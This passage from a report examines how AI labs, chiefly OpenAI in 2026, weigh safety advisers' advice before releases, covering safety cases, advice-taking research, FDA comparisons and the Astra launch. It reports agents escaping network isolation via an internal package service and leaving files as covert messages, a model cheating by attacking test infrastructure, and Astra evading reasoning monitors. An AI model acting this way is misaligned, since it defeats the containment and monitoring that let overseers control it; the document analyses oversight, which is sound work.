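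If the experts start early, they would be studying an unfinished model, and another month of training could remove the fault they found or add a worse one. They could do most of the work on an early version and spend the last few days repeating the most important parts on the final one. OpenAI's rules allow this. The company may put a mid-development version through its Preparedness Framework if it forecasts a severe risk, and its legal framework for California and the EU also allows it to assess risks during development.

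The laboratory can instead make the launch date depend on the study's result, for example by telling customers that the agent will be available two weeks after the study ends if the results are acceptable. The safety lead then no longer needs to ask for anything. To launch sooner, the head of sales would have to ask for an exception and explain why the company could do without the evidence.

OpenAI took this approach to training runs in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said that staff had to bring the runs up to the new requirements before continuing their work, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Doing the same for a product is harder because customers make plans and a competitor may release first. A company can reduce this difficulty by promising customers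 a range of dates, and by waiting until the study is halfway through to announce that range.

### Two disputes over testing time

In both public disputes over testing time at OpenAI, the newspapers did not name the critics. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressed to rush new tests for catastrophic risk so that the GPT-4o model could launch in May as planned. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and the tests took one week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

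These accounts are compatible, because a team can complete every test on its list in a week and still have no time to follow up an odd result. The report suggests that the company had settled on a date before it had the results, the same situation the safety lead faces on day 4. It doesn't show that anyone recommended a delay and lost the argument, or that the tests missed a danger in GPT-4o.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers, who once had months to examine a new model, now had days. Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. His reply is partly persuasive, because a shorter testing period need not mean less testing if a computer can run overnight what used to take a team a month.

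But automation only speeds up tests that somebody has already thought of. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that when it gave a few of its staff a model trained to work for long periods, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the model's persistence, which gives it more chances to do something unwanted. None of the imagined agent's 400 runs lasted longer than an hour, so 4,000 more of the same length would not show what it does on the second day of a task.

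In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its new requirements slow the pace of releases. Its models still follow one another quickly. Between 7 October and 9 November, OpenAI announced on its safety page an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the report on GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6 Cyber. Some of these may have needed little new testing.

Outsiders could judge this better if each safety report stated when testers received the final version of the model, when they finished, and which tests they skipped for lack of time. The report would also have to appear by launch day, because one published months later is poor evidence of what the advisers knew when the company decided to release the model. Bogen complained in 2025 that AI companies were releasing models well before the safety documents they had promised, or without them.

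### Safety cases and a review at each stage

In a safety case, the company explains why it thinks a launch is safe, which a set of test scores cannot show on its own. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that industries where failures can kill have long used safety cases.

The main claim in a case for the imagined agent might be that it can safely repair software on customers' networks. That claim would rest on two others, that the agent cannot reach administrators' passwords and that a monitor will stop it within a minute if it does. Each would need its own evidence. The safety lead could then challenge a particular claim, for instance by showing that the monitor fails when the agent works slowly. A specific objection like this is easier to act on than a general feeling that the launch is too early.

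On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in training. It wrote that these structured safety documents "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, during which agents may learn to reach their goals in ways that nobody intended. OpenAI was still working on the rules, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

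Several of the guidelines would strengthen an adviser's position. The documents should include dissents written as "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that the project has failed and explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve the documents. thezvi, who summarises the list in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that approval does not depend on one level of management. Developers should also track how well models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level of recognition at which further work must stop. They should keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter.

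These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI excluded internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. On their own, the guidelines would not have given the safety lead a safety case to challenge before Monday's launch. The programme also lost one of its leaders, Jasmine Wang, almost at once. She was among the three researchers whose dismissal became public on 1 October.

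OpenAI's statement of 18 November covers the later stages, each with its own safety review. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the tests for each stage. Before staff may use a model for practical work, testers check whether it tries to get round security restrictions. They also replay recorded jobs from Codex, the company's programming assistant, to see how the model tends to behave, and examine how easily a monitor can follow its reasoning.

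The lab must gather more evidence before it releases the model to the public. Testers run further alignment and safety tests, attack the safeguards with an automated system and publish the results. Outside testers also test the most capable models. Staff then review the alarms that monitors raised during internal use and look for changes in the model's behaviour.

The alarms are especially useful to an adviser who is short of time. If the imagined agent had spent a month repairing the laboratory's own software, the safety lead would know what it did with passwords in thousands of real tasks, some lasting days, without asking for a special study. Using the agent this way would also carry risks, because it would be working near the company's code and messages. Engineers who came to rely on the agent might not welcome advice to switch it off.

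OpenAI mentions safety cases in the November statement, but it is less clear whether each review requires a full one or could consist of a meeting about test scores. If a release goes wrong, an investigator should ask for the written argument the reviewers had in front of them and its date.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, as it usually is ten days before a launch, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) puts that burden on developers, who should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. This seems fair, because developers choose to build the model and have the best access to it. OpenAI's arrangements come close to this principle in some places and depart from it in others.

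| Arrangement | Who has to make the case | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Capability finding, 2025 framework | In practice, whoever suspects danger when the automated scores are low | The SAG may close the matter or ask for a deep dive |
| Safeguards finding, 2025 framework | The staff who propose the safeguards | The SAG can ask for more tests, but leadership may go ahead |
| Training guidelines, September 2026 | Those who want the run to continue | The run should wait |
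| Stage reviews, November 2026 | Those who want to move the model on | The model should stay at its present stage |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | The company | Open, since nobody has yet settled who would judge |

The first row matters most for the safety lead. If the agent scores below the indicative threshold, the SAG may stop there, and nobody has to write a safeguards report. He would then need evidence of danger to get a deep dive, even though the deep dive might be what produces that evidence. One remedy is to require a positive argument that the model is below the threshold, as Anthropic's policy did until February 2026. Another is to give a deep dive to some low-scoring models chosen at random, which would also show how often the automated tests miss something.

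A burden of proof can be too strict. Nobody can prove that an agent will never misuse a password, so a company that waited for such proof would never release one. The rules therefore have to specify how much evidence is enough, and for what use. For example, a company could claim that its agent misuses a password in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks and that a monitor catches nine in ten misuses. Testers can check that claim, and customers can judge it.

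A required safety case may also become a formality. A team that needs one by a deadline will produce one, and because it knows the conclusion before it starts, it will tend to look for evidence that fits. Tired reviewers may then approve a long document because every section has been filled in. thezvi, who welcomed OpenAI's guidelines, doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and is uneasy about relying on lists of risks.

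Before the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet and from one another. According to 日本時事新聞, the agents got round both barriers through an internal service that supplied software packages. They left files there as messages to one another and used the service to reach the internet. A safety case written in June could have listed every barrier and described each correctly but still missed the package service.

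A written argument still has advantages. If the June document had claimed that the agents had no way to communicate, a critic could have tried to find one, and investigators could later have seen which claim was false and who had approved it. A spoken assurance that containment is strong gives neither of them much to check. But a bad safety case can do harm if it makes a chief executive more confident than the scores alone would have.

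The defence works only if someone looks for flaws in the argument while there is still time to act on them. Outside assessors could do some of this. OpenAI describes their work as "complementing our safety cases", according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but Apollo Research's assessment takes four months, which is too long for most launches. For a particular release, the laboratory could give one engineer from another team two weeks and full access to the evidence to write a case against the argument.

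A board can check whether its reviews have become a formality by asking how many safety cases the reviewers sent back in the past year and what changed as a result. It could also have someone put a serious but hidden error into a practice case, such as a monitor test that used the wrong version of the model. If the reviewers approve the case, the directors have reason to doubt the other approvals.

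## How leaders weigh advice, and how to tell whether it counted

Before reading the safety lead's report, the imagined chief executive guessed that the agent had a 10% chance of leaving its task in the first month. In the report, he estimates 30%. Psychologists have studied how far people move their estimates towards an adviser's, mostly by asking students to guess simple quantities. Economists have worked out when a leader should follow the advice of someone who knows more than she does.

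### How far people move towards advice

In the usual experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, such as the value of the coins in a jar. The participant then sees somebody else's estimate and may revise the first one. Researchers measure the change with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If the chief executive raises her estimate from 10% to 16% after reading the safety lead's estimate of 30%, the weight she gave his advice is (16 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10), or 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored him, and 1 means she adopted his figure. When two people know about the same amount, averaging their estimates, a weight of 0.5, usually works well because their errors partly cancel. If he knows more than she does, she should move more than halfway to his figure.

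Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight participants gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Participants favoured their own opinions over the advice. They also judged advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets on 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and still only 48% when the adviser sounded good. Information about the adviser's quality was the only feature that predicted the weight people gave to advice independently of the other features. Leaders may therefore listen more to advisers if their laboratory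 keeps a record of the advisers' past warnings.

A chief executive might give advice more or less weight than the participants in these experiments did. She can question the safety lead for an hour, whereas participants usually saw only a number from a stranger. She has also promised customers a launch, while participants had not committed to any estimate of the number of coins.

### Whether power makes people listen less

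*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) examines whether powerful people take less advice. The researchers first surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time work. Each person rated their own power at work, and about four colleagues rated how open that person was to advice. Colleagues rated those who felt more powerful as less open to advice, but the link was weak and appeared only after the researchers controlled for other differences, such as how good a leader colleagues thought the person was. Colleagues also tended to rate people who took advice as better leaders, so a chief executive who fears that listening will make her look weak may be mistaken.

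In a second study, 63 students estimated university fees, and those who felt more powerful again used advice less. Neither study could show that power was the cause. In the third, 254 adults estimated the value of coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had held power, some about a time when they had lacked it, and a control group about recent meals. The advice was correct to the nearest dollar, though participants did not know this. Those who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, against 0.28 for those who had written about lacking power and 0.26 for the control group. They were also more confident in their first estimates, which were no more accurate than anyone else's.

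In the fourth study, 126 students received real advice of mixed quality. The high-power group gave the advice a weight of 0.19, and the low-power group gave it 0.25. The high-power group's final estimates of university fees were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the low-power group, but this gap could plausibly be chance (p = 0.086). The evidence that power reduces the use of advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the final judgement worse.

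Tost, Gino and Larrick found much larger effects in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (2012). In their first experiment, 107 students guessed people's weight from photographs. Those who had written about having power completely ignored the advice they were given in 66% of their judgements, compared with 34% in the control group and 26% in the low-power group.

The next two experiments, with 132 and 199 participants, tested whether expertise would overcome this. In the larger one, participants learned that their adviser had been either among the top 5% of performers in an earlier session or average. The low-power group ignored the expert in 7% of judgements and the average adviser in 31%. The adviser's expertise made no real difference to the high-power group, which ignored the expert in 56% of judgements and the average adviser in 53%. Tost and colleagues suggest that powerful people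 treat an expert as a rival. In a fourth experiment, making powerful participants feel cooperative towards their advisers led them to give experts more weight.

These results need particular caution before a company draws a lesson from them about how a safety lead should present his case. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in May 2025 after investigating her work, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). She denied any misconduct in an interview with Byrne (2025), *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*. The website Many Co-Authors, where her collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four of these experiments. The organisers have not checked the collaborators' answers, and a listing is not an accusation.

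The size of the effect is also a reason for doubt. In their second experiment, Tost and colleagues used coin jars and a writing task much like those in See and colleagues' third study. The high-power group gave advice a weight of 0.14 and the low-power group gave it 0.63, a gap about five times as large as the one See and colleagues found. See and colleagues' smaller figures are the safer guide. Neither team studied anyone who ran a company, and writing a few sentences about power is a poor substitute for holding it for years.

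### When the better-informed person really decides

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained in 1997 how a subordinate can control decisions that formally belong to the leader. In their model, a leader and a subordinate can each work to find out which of several projects is best. If the leader finds out, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his favourite, and she accepts it if their interests are close enough that it is probably better for her than doing nothing. If neither finds out, they do nothing, because at least one project is so bad that nobody would pick at random.

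A subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and his superior is not. Suppose she has a 30% chance of working out the answer herself and he has a 60% chance. He then effectively decides in 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, of cases. If a busier schedule cuts her chance to 10%, his share rises to 54%, although her formal powers have not changed.

The leader could regain control by studying the tests more closely, but her subordinate would then have less reason to study them, because his work would more often be redundant. Suppose her chance of knowing the answer rises from 30% to 60% and his falls from 60% to 40%. The chance that at least one of them knows it rises only from 72% to 76%. Aghion and Tirole therefore see a trade-off between the leader's control and the subordinate's initiative. A leader may do better by handing over the decision if the subordinate's extra effort is worth more to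 her than the control she loses.

This model predicts that a tired chief executive with a Friday deadline will depend heavily on her safety lead. But in the model, nothing goes ahead unless someone persuades the leader, whereas the imagined company will launch on Monday unless she intervenes. Her lack of time may therefore help whoever prepared the launch. The head of research also understands the agent better than she does, and if she trusts him more than she trusts the safety lead, he has the real authority.

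A leader in the model knows when she is uninformed, but the experiments suggest that real leaders may not. See and colleagues' participants became more confident without becoming more accurate. A chief executive who wrongly believes she understands the test results will keep a decision she should have left to her adviser.

### When an objection should stop a launch

Even a leader who listens carefully should sometimes release against advice. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing the agent now would gain $40 million and a serious failure would cost $1 billion. Releasing is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 4%, because 4% of $1 billion is $40 million. Before hearing from the safety lead, she puts the chance at 2% and plans to launch.

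The safety lead objects to 80% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 20 would be unsafe and 980 safe, so he would object to 16 unsafe systems and 98 safe ones. Since 16 of those 114 objections would be to unsafe systems, his objection raises the chance that this system is unsafe from 2% to about 14%, and the leader holds the release.

Now suppose he objects to 80% of unsafe systems but also to 60% of safe ones. He would object to the same 16 unsafe systems and to 588 safe ones. An objection then raises the estimated chance of failure only to 16 in 604, or about 2.6%. The launch goes ahead, even though his memo might be identical in both cases.

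The second version of the adviser still gives her some information, because the chance of failure falls to about 1% if he doesn't object. But neither answer moves that chance across the 4% threshold, so he never changes her decision. With these figures, an adviser who catches 80% of unsafe systems can influence her decision only if he objects to fewer than about 39% of safe ones.

She would also lose money by always obeying him. Over the 1,000 systems, she would give up 23,520 in gains from safe releases and save 15,360 by avoiding 16 failures. Obeying the more selective adviser would save the same 15,360 but give up only 3,920 in gains. An override is therefore weak evidence of recklessness unless one also knows how often the adviser objects.

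The result depends on several assumptions, and small changes to them can reverse the decision. The table shows what happens after the selective adviser objects.

| Assumption | Chance of failure after the objection | Release if below | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 14% | 4% | Hold |
| She starts at 0.5% instead of 2% | 3.9% | 4% | Release |
| She ignores the four-fifths of the damage that would fall on outsiders | 14% | 20% | Release |
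| He is repeating a test result that she has already taken into account | 2% | 4% | Release |

The second row shows why a dispute over one launch may be about what the chief executive believed beforehand. If the laboratory's last ten launches went well, her initial estimate of the risk may be so low that even a good adviser cannot persuade her to stop the eleventh. In the third row, she and the adviser agree about the danger but disagree about whose losses count, which more tests would not settle.

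The example also assumes that she must either release the agent or lose the whole gain. Suppose she could instead delay for two weeks, losing 2 but giving the testers an even chance of finding and removing the fault. At a 2.6% chance of failure the expected loss is about 26, so the delay would reduce it by about 13. She should accept the delay even if the adviser proposing it objects to 60% of safe systems. An adviser who often raises false alarms can therefore still be right to ask for a short delay.

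Finally, the leader would have to know how often the adviser objects to safe systems, and with only a few launches a year she almost certainly does not. She will probably judge him by her impression instead, so the uneven reputations in Yaniv and Kleinberger's studies matter here.

### Why an adviser might keep quiet

In the example, six out of seven of the good adviser's objections concern systems that would have been safe, which is unavoidable when failures are rare. There is about a 64% chance that his first three objections will all be false alarms. If they are, a chief executive who counts his mistakes will trust him less, even though his advice does her far more good than harm.

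Suppose an adviser thinks an agent has a 6% chance of serious failure, which is above the leader's limit. She should hold the release. But if he objects and she launches anyway, there is a 94% chance that nothing will happen and that he will look like an alarmist when a worse model arrives in the spring. Because he can foresee this, he may save his objection for that model.

The adviser can do a lot of damage by staying silent. If he drops half of his objections at random, the rest are no more convincing than before, because an objection still means a 14% chance of failure. But he now fails to object to 12 of the 20 unsafe systems, up from 4. If he drops only his weakest objections, the rest will carry more weight, but the chief executive loses the information in the weak ones. She may also keep reading his silence as approval.

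A laboratory can reduce this pressure by asking the safety lead for the probability of a failure or serious near miss, instead of asking whether he objects to the launch. He could then write "6%" in this case and "1%" in another without asking the leader to stop anything, and she could compare each estimate with the highest risk she would accept. Over several years, she could also check whether about 6% of the launches he had rated at 6% led to such events. She would need dozens of launches to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, so the laboratory should also ask for forecasts of smaller events, such as whether a monitor will miss a test attack within the first month.

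### How often a drug regulator follows its advisers

No AI laboratory has published how often its leaders follow their advisers. The closest measured comparison is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. It can consult a committee of outside experts, along with some patients and representatives of consumers and industry. The committee usually votes, but the agency can decide otherwise.

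Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA acted against its advisory committees' advice 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those disagreements, the committee had been favourable and the FDA was more restrictive, according to Stat News' *The FDA disagrees with its own expert panels how often?* (2019). Joseph Ross, who led the research, said in MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) that a divided vote was the only major predictor of disagreement. Media attention and committee members' conflicts of interest made no clear difference.

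*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered 409 meetings about prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared, or 88%. For first approvals of new drugs, the results depend on how long after the vote one checks.

| When Daval and colleagues checked | Favourable votes that the FDA followed by approving | Unfavourable votes that it followed by not approving |
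|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
| November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

Whether the FDA appears stricter or more lenient than its advisory committees depends on when the decisions are counted. After one year, the FDA was stricter than its advisers in 22 of 30 disagreements. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding, which also used a one-year limit. By November 2022 the balance had reversed, with only five drugs still unapproved after a favourable vote and 20 approved after an unfavourable one.

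An approval that comes years after a negative vote does not necessarily mean the FDA overrode the committee, because the company may have run another trial in the meantime. The typical approval took 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. But the FDA rarely went back to a committee with the new evidence. It did so for only eight drugs, and approved all eight.

Three FDA drug reviews involved advice similar to a safety lead's request to wait for a longer study. Advisory committees voted to delay selinexor and olaparib until trial results arrived, but the FDA approved both drugs before then. A committee also voted to defer a decision on a new use of pembrolizumab in breast cancer until more trial results arrived. The FDA waited for those results, then approved the new use without going back to the committee. Recording all three cases only as "approved after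 a negative vote" would miss that the FDA waited in the pembrolizumab case.

The FDA followed its advisers less often when the product was already on sale. Zhang and colleagues found 27 meetings about safety measures such as new warnings or a withdrawal. The FDA departed from the advice after 13 of them, and in 12 of those cases it had not taken the recommended measure within a year, according to Zhang in RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*. Daval and colleagues found only three such refusals in 26 votes, but they looked only at prescription drugs and allowed more time. The difference suggests that the FDA often acted on this advice eventually. A year is a long time to delay a warning about a dangerous drug, and it would be far too long to wait before acting on a faulty AI agent.

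High agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees does not prove that the votes changed the agency's decisions. Daval and colleagues suggest that the committees may have convinced the agency, that they may have predicted its decision, or that the agency may have organised the meetings to favour the answer it wanted. The committees and the agency also read much the same trial results, so they would often agree even if neither listened to the other. The FDA says it pays more attention to the reasoning behind a vote than to the count, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree*. If so, an adviser could lose the vote and still influence the decision.

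The agency also chooses when to ask for advice. It held 50 committee meetings on drugs in 2012 and only 18 in 2021, while its rate of agreement hardly changed. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, suggests that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy but avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. The drop in meetings is consistent with this explanation, but also with an effort to save time and money. In either case, a rate of agreement leaves out every decision on which the leader did not ask for advice.

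Advisers probably have less influence at an AI laboratory than at the FDA. The FDA doesn't profit from sales of the drugs it approves, while a laboratory's chief executive is judging her own product and has a competitor to worry about. The FDA's committee members are outsiders who keep their jobs whatever they recommend. The law requires their meetings to be open, so the public could see that the FDA had approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a nearly unanimous vote against it, and the agency's reputation suffered. A chief executive who overrides her safety lead can usually expect that nobody outside the company will find out.

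Company advisers work with the product for months, while an FDA committee meets for a day or so. Advisers also have the advantage of being able to get a fault fixed before anyone has to vote. Nobody knows which of these differences matters most, so the FDA's 88% figure is no guide to how often laboratories follow advice. Even with public votes and twelve years of data, researchers could not tell whether the committees had influenced the FDA or the FDA had already agreed with them.

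### Four questions about a release

For a single release, someone with access to the documents can judge an adviser's influence more accurately than by using a rate of agreement. Suppose the company launches the agent to forty customers on Monday, with a monitor attached, and announces that it "listened carefully to safety experts". A board member wants to know whether the safety lead had any influence on the launch.

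Anyone judging whether an adviser's advice counted should first find out what the adviser recommended before the decision. A memo asking for "no more than forty customers and a monitor that stops the agent within a minute" is good evidence. A memo that "raises concerns about password handling" is much weaker, because almost any launch could be said to fit it. The person judging also needs to know that the memo reached the chief executive, who cannot follow or override advice that a manager kept from her.

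The hardest question is what the company would have done without the advice. In the experiments, researchers know this because every participant writes down an estimate before seeing the advice. A company seldom has such a record, but it usually has an earlier plan to compare with the final decision. If Tuesday's draft announcement offered the agent to every customer, the safety lead's memo is a likely reason the plan had changed by Friday. But if the engineers had already reported on Monday that they had enough computing capacity for just forty customers, his advice may have added only the monitor.

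The laboratory could get better evidence by asking the chief executive to write down her decision and her estimate of the risk before she reads the recommendation. But people tend to stick to a judgement once they have formed it, so she might find it harder to change her mind after signing a note that says "launch". It would be safer for her to record only the estimate and leave the decision open.

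The board member should then ask what the company gave up by following the advice. If limiting the launch to forty customers meant giving up $10 million in sales, the chief executive probably had a strong reason, and the advice is a good candidate. If the monitor was ready and cost nothing to attach, she might have agreed just to end the meeting. A larger sacrifice is stronger evidence that the advice influenced her, but it doesn't show that the advice was more useful. Advice to attach a free monitor is excellent if the monitor prevents a break-in, even though accepting it is weak evidence of the adviser's influence.

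How well an outsider can judge whether advice counted depends on what record exists and who made it. A dated memo with the chief executive's reply is the best evidence, particularly if the board received a copy at the time. A company's statement after the launch is weaker, because the company gains from appearing to have listened. Unnamed employees may know what happened, but they may have seen only part of it or have a grievance. An account is more credible when sources with opposing interests, such as the company and a critical former employee, agree on it.

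| Question | Good evidence of influence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What did the adviser recommend beforehand? | A specific request that reached the decision-maker in time | General worries, or a report from after the decision |
| What would have happened otherwise? | An earlier plan for a wider or faster release | A smaller release that the company had already planned for other reasons |
| What did it cost to follow the advice? | Lost sales, a missed date or a competitor's lead | A change that was free or nearly finished |
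| What record exists? | Documents from the time, with copies outside management | The company's later account, or one unnamed source |

The four questions also apply to releases that went ahead. If the chief executive launches to everyone on Monday, the board member can still ask whether the memo changed anything smaller, such as the default settings or the hours when engineers watch the agent. The outcome of the launch is irrelevant to these questions. At a 2.6% chance of failure, about 97 launches in 100 will go well, including most of those an adviser rightly opposed.

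An adviser's influence is easy to miss when a team acts before the adviser objects. A product team may remove a risky feature in March because it expects the safety lead to object in June. The safety lead then has nothing to recommend about that feature, and no document links the change to him. Interviews with the engineers may reveal his influence, as may the dates when features were dropped from the plan. A company will be tempted to claim a lot of this influence, so the board member should ask for examples.

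### What a record without overrides can mean

Suppose the board member finds that the chief executive followed the safety lead's recommendation on every one of the past ten releases. This record could have explanations other than deference to advisers, though the company might present it as proof of deference.

If she did defer to the adviser, the earlier plans should differ from the final decisions in at least a few of the ten cases. If they match in all ten, she and the adviser simply agreed, perhaps because they share good judgement, because the models were plainly safe, or because she chose an adviser who thinks as she does.

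The safety lead may also have recommended only what he expected her to accept, such as the limited launch when he wanted to wait for the 30-day study. If she accepted, the file shows that his recommendation was followed. After ten launches like this he has a perfect record, although he may never have received what he thought was necessary.

Early drafts of an adviser's recommendations could help show whether he asked for less than he wanted, as could an anonymous survey asking safety staff whether they had wanted more than they requested. A laboratory could also require each recommendation to state both what the adviser would choose if delay cost the company nothing and what he recommends given that it does. If the two answers match ten times in a row, either the cost of delay happened not to matter for any of those models, which is unlikely, or he is no longer answering the first question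 honestly.

It can be a healthy sign if a chief executive has overridden her technical adviser a few times, because it shows that he asks for things he may not get. Frequent overrides are harder to interpret, because they may come from a chief executive who doesn't listen or from an adviser who objects to 60% of safe systems. To tell which, the board would have to look at what he objected to and how those releases turned out. It should also count the launches on which nobody asked him, since a chief executive who bypasses her adviser whenever she expects an objection will never have to override him.

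## Releases delayed, limited or dropped after technical review

A laboratory that holds back a model usually cites safety, but it rarely publishes what its advisers asked for. The fullest records come from OpenAI in 2026. Even there, outsiders can only partly establish what the advisers recommended, what the company would otherwise have done, what it lost by holding back and what records exist.

Laboratories were holding back models before the written frameworks existed. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own later account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began selling Claude in 2023, when the gap between Claude and other companies' public systems had narrowed. Anthropic had no customers waiting for the model in 2022, so it did not break any commitments to them by holding it back.

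In July 2025 OpenAI was a week away from publishing the weights of a new model when Sam Altman postponed it. He wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and that he didn't know how long this would take. It was the model's second delay that summer, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). The earlier plan is clear in this case, and Altman had a good reason to wait, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. The delay came a year before the Hugging Face break-in, so the scrutiny that followed the break-in can't explain it. But it is unclear from the announcement whether an adviser asked for the tests, Altman wanted them himself, or the model wasn't ready.

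### How OpenAI came to call Astra "Critical"

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on test results from the previous few days and on experts' assessments, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which it published the next day. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

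The finding had immediate consequences because OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. The finding very probably caused the pause, which followed soon after. The pause may have been the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI still intended to release Astra.

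On 1 September, OpenAI changed its finding on Astra from "cannot rule out" Critical to Critical. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some of the evidence. Staff had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and supervised it without suggesting ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences. Astra broke out of the official version after another 12 hours. In the kernel test, it gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

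Irregular, an outside security company, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But the company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have used these results to argue that Astra had reached only High, the lower level, because one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems and the outside testers had found a limit. Instead, it chose the higher level, which obliged it to do more. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) determines the level, so the advisers may have had more influence here than at any later point. However, OpenAI describes the finding as the company's own and has not published the group's reasoning. The label also had some commercial value, since customers learned from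 it that no earlier OpenAI model had been so capable.

### What changed before Astra's release

OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. A limited set of organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. For most customers, the release was delayed more than restricted.

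The main restriction was on advanced cybersecurity work, for which only a small group of testers could use Astra at first. Access would then widen through Daybreak Blue, a programme for security defenders. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% for the Daybreak Blue version.

OpenAI would probably have restricted Astra's cyber functions in much the same way without the August finding. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, completed 5% of the same tasks in its standard version and 90% with Daybreak Blue. The finding more plausibly led to the delay, the initial period with only a few testers, and stronger protection against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model.

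Some of that protection came from training. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

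Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. An investigator should check whether the SAG had this caveat in writing before the launch.

OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra. A separate system reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task that appears to go beyond the user's instructions. It runs while Astra is working, so Astra may do harm before the system stops it. For some requests from developers' own software, the system can send an alert but cannot stop the task automatically.

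The monitor also had a known weakness at launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. A cautious adviser could have asked OpenAI to wait until it understood this better, but no such request is public.

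### What the record shows about the advisers

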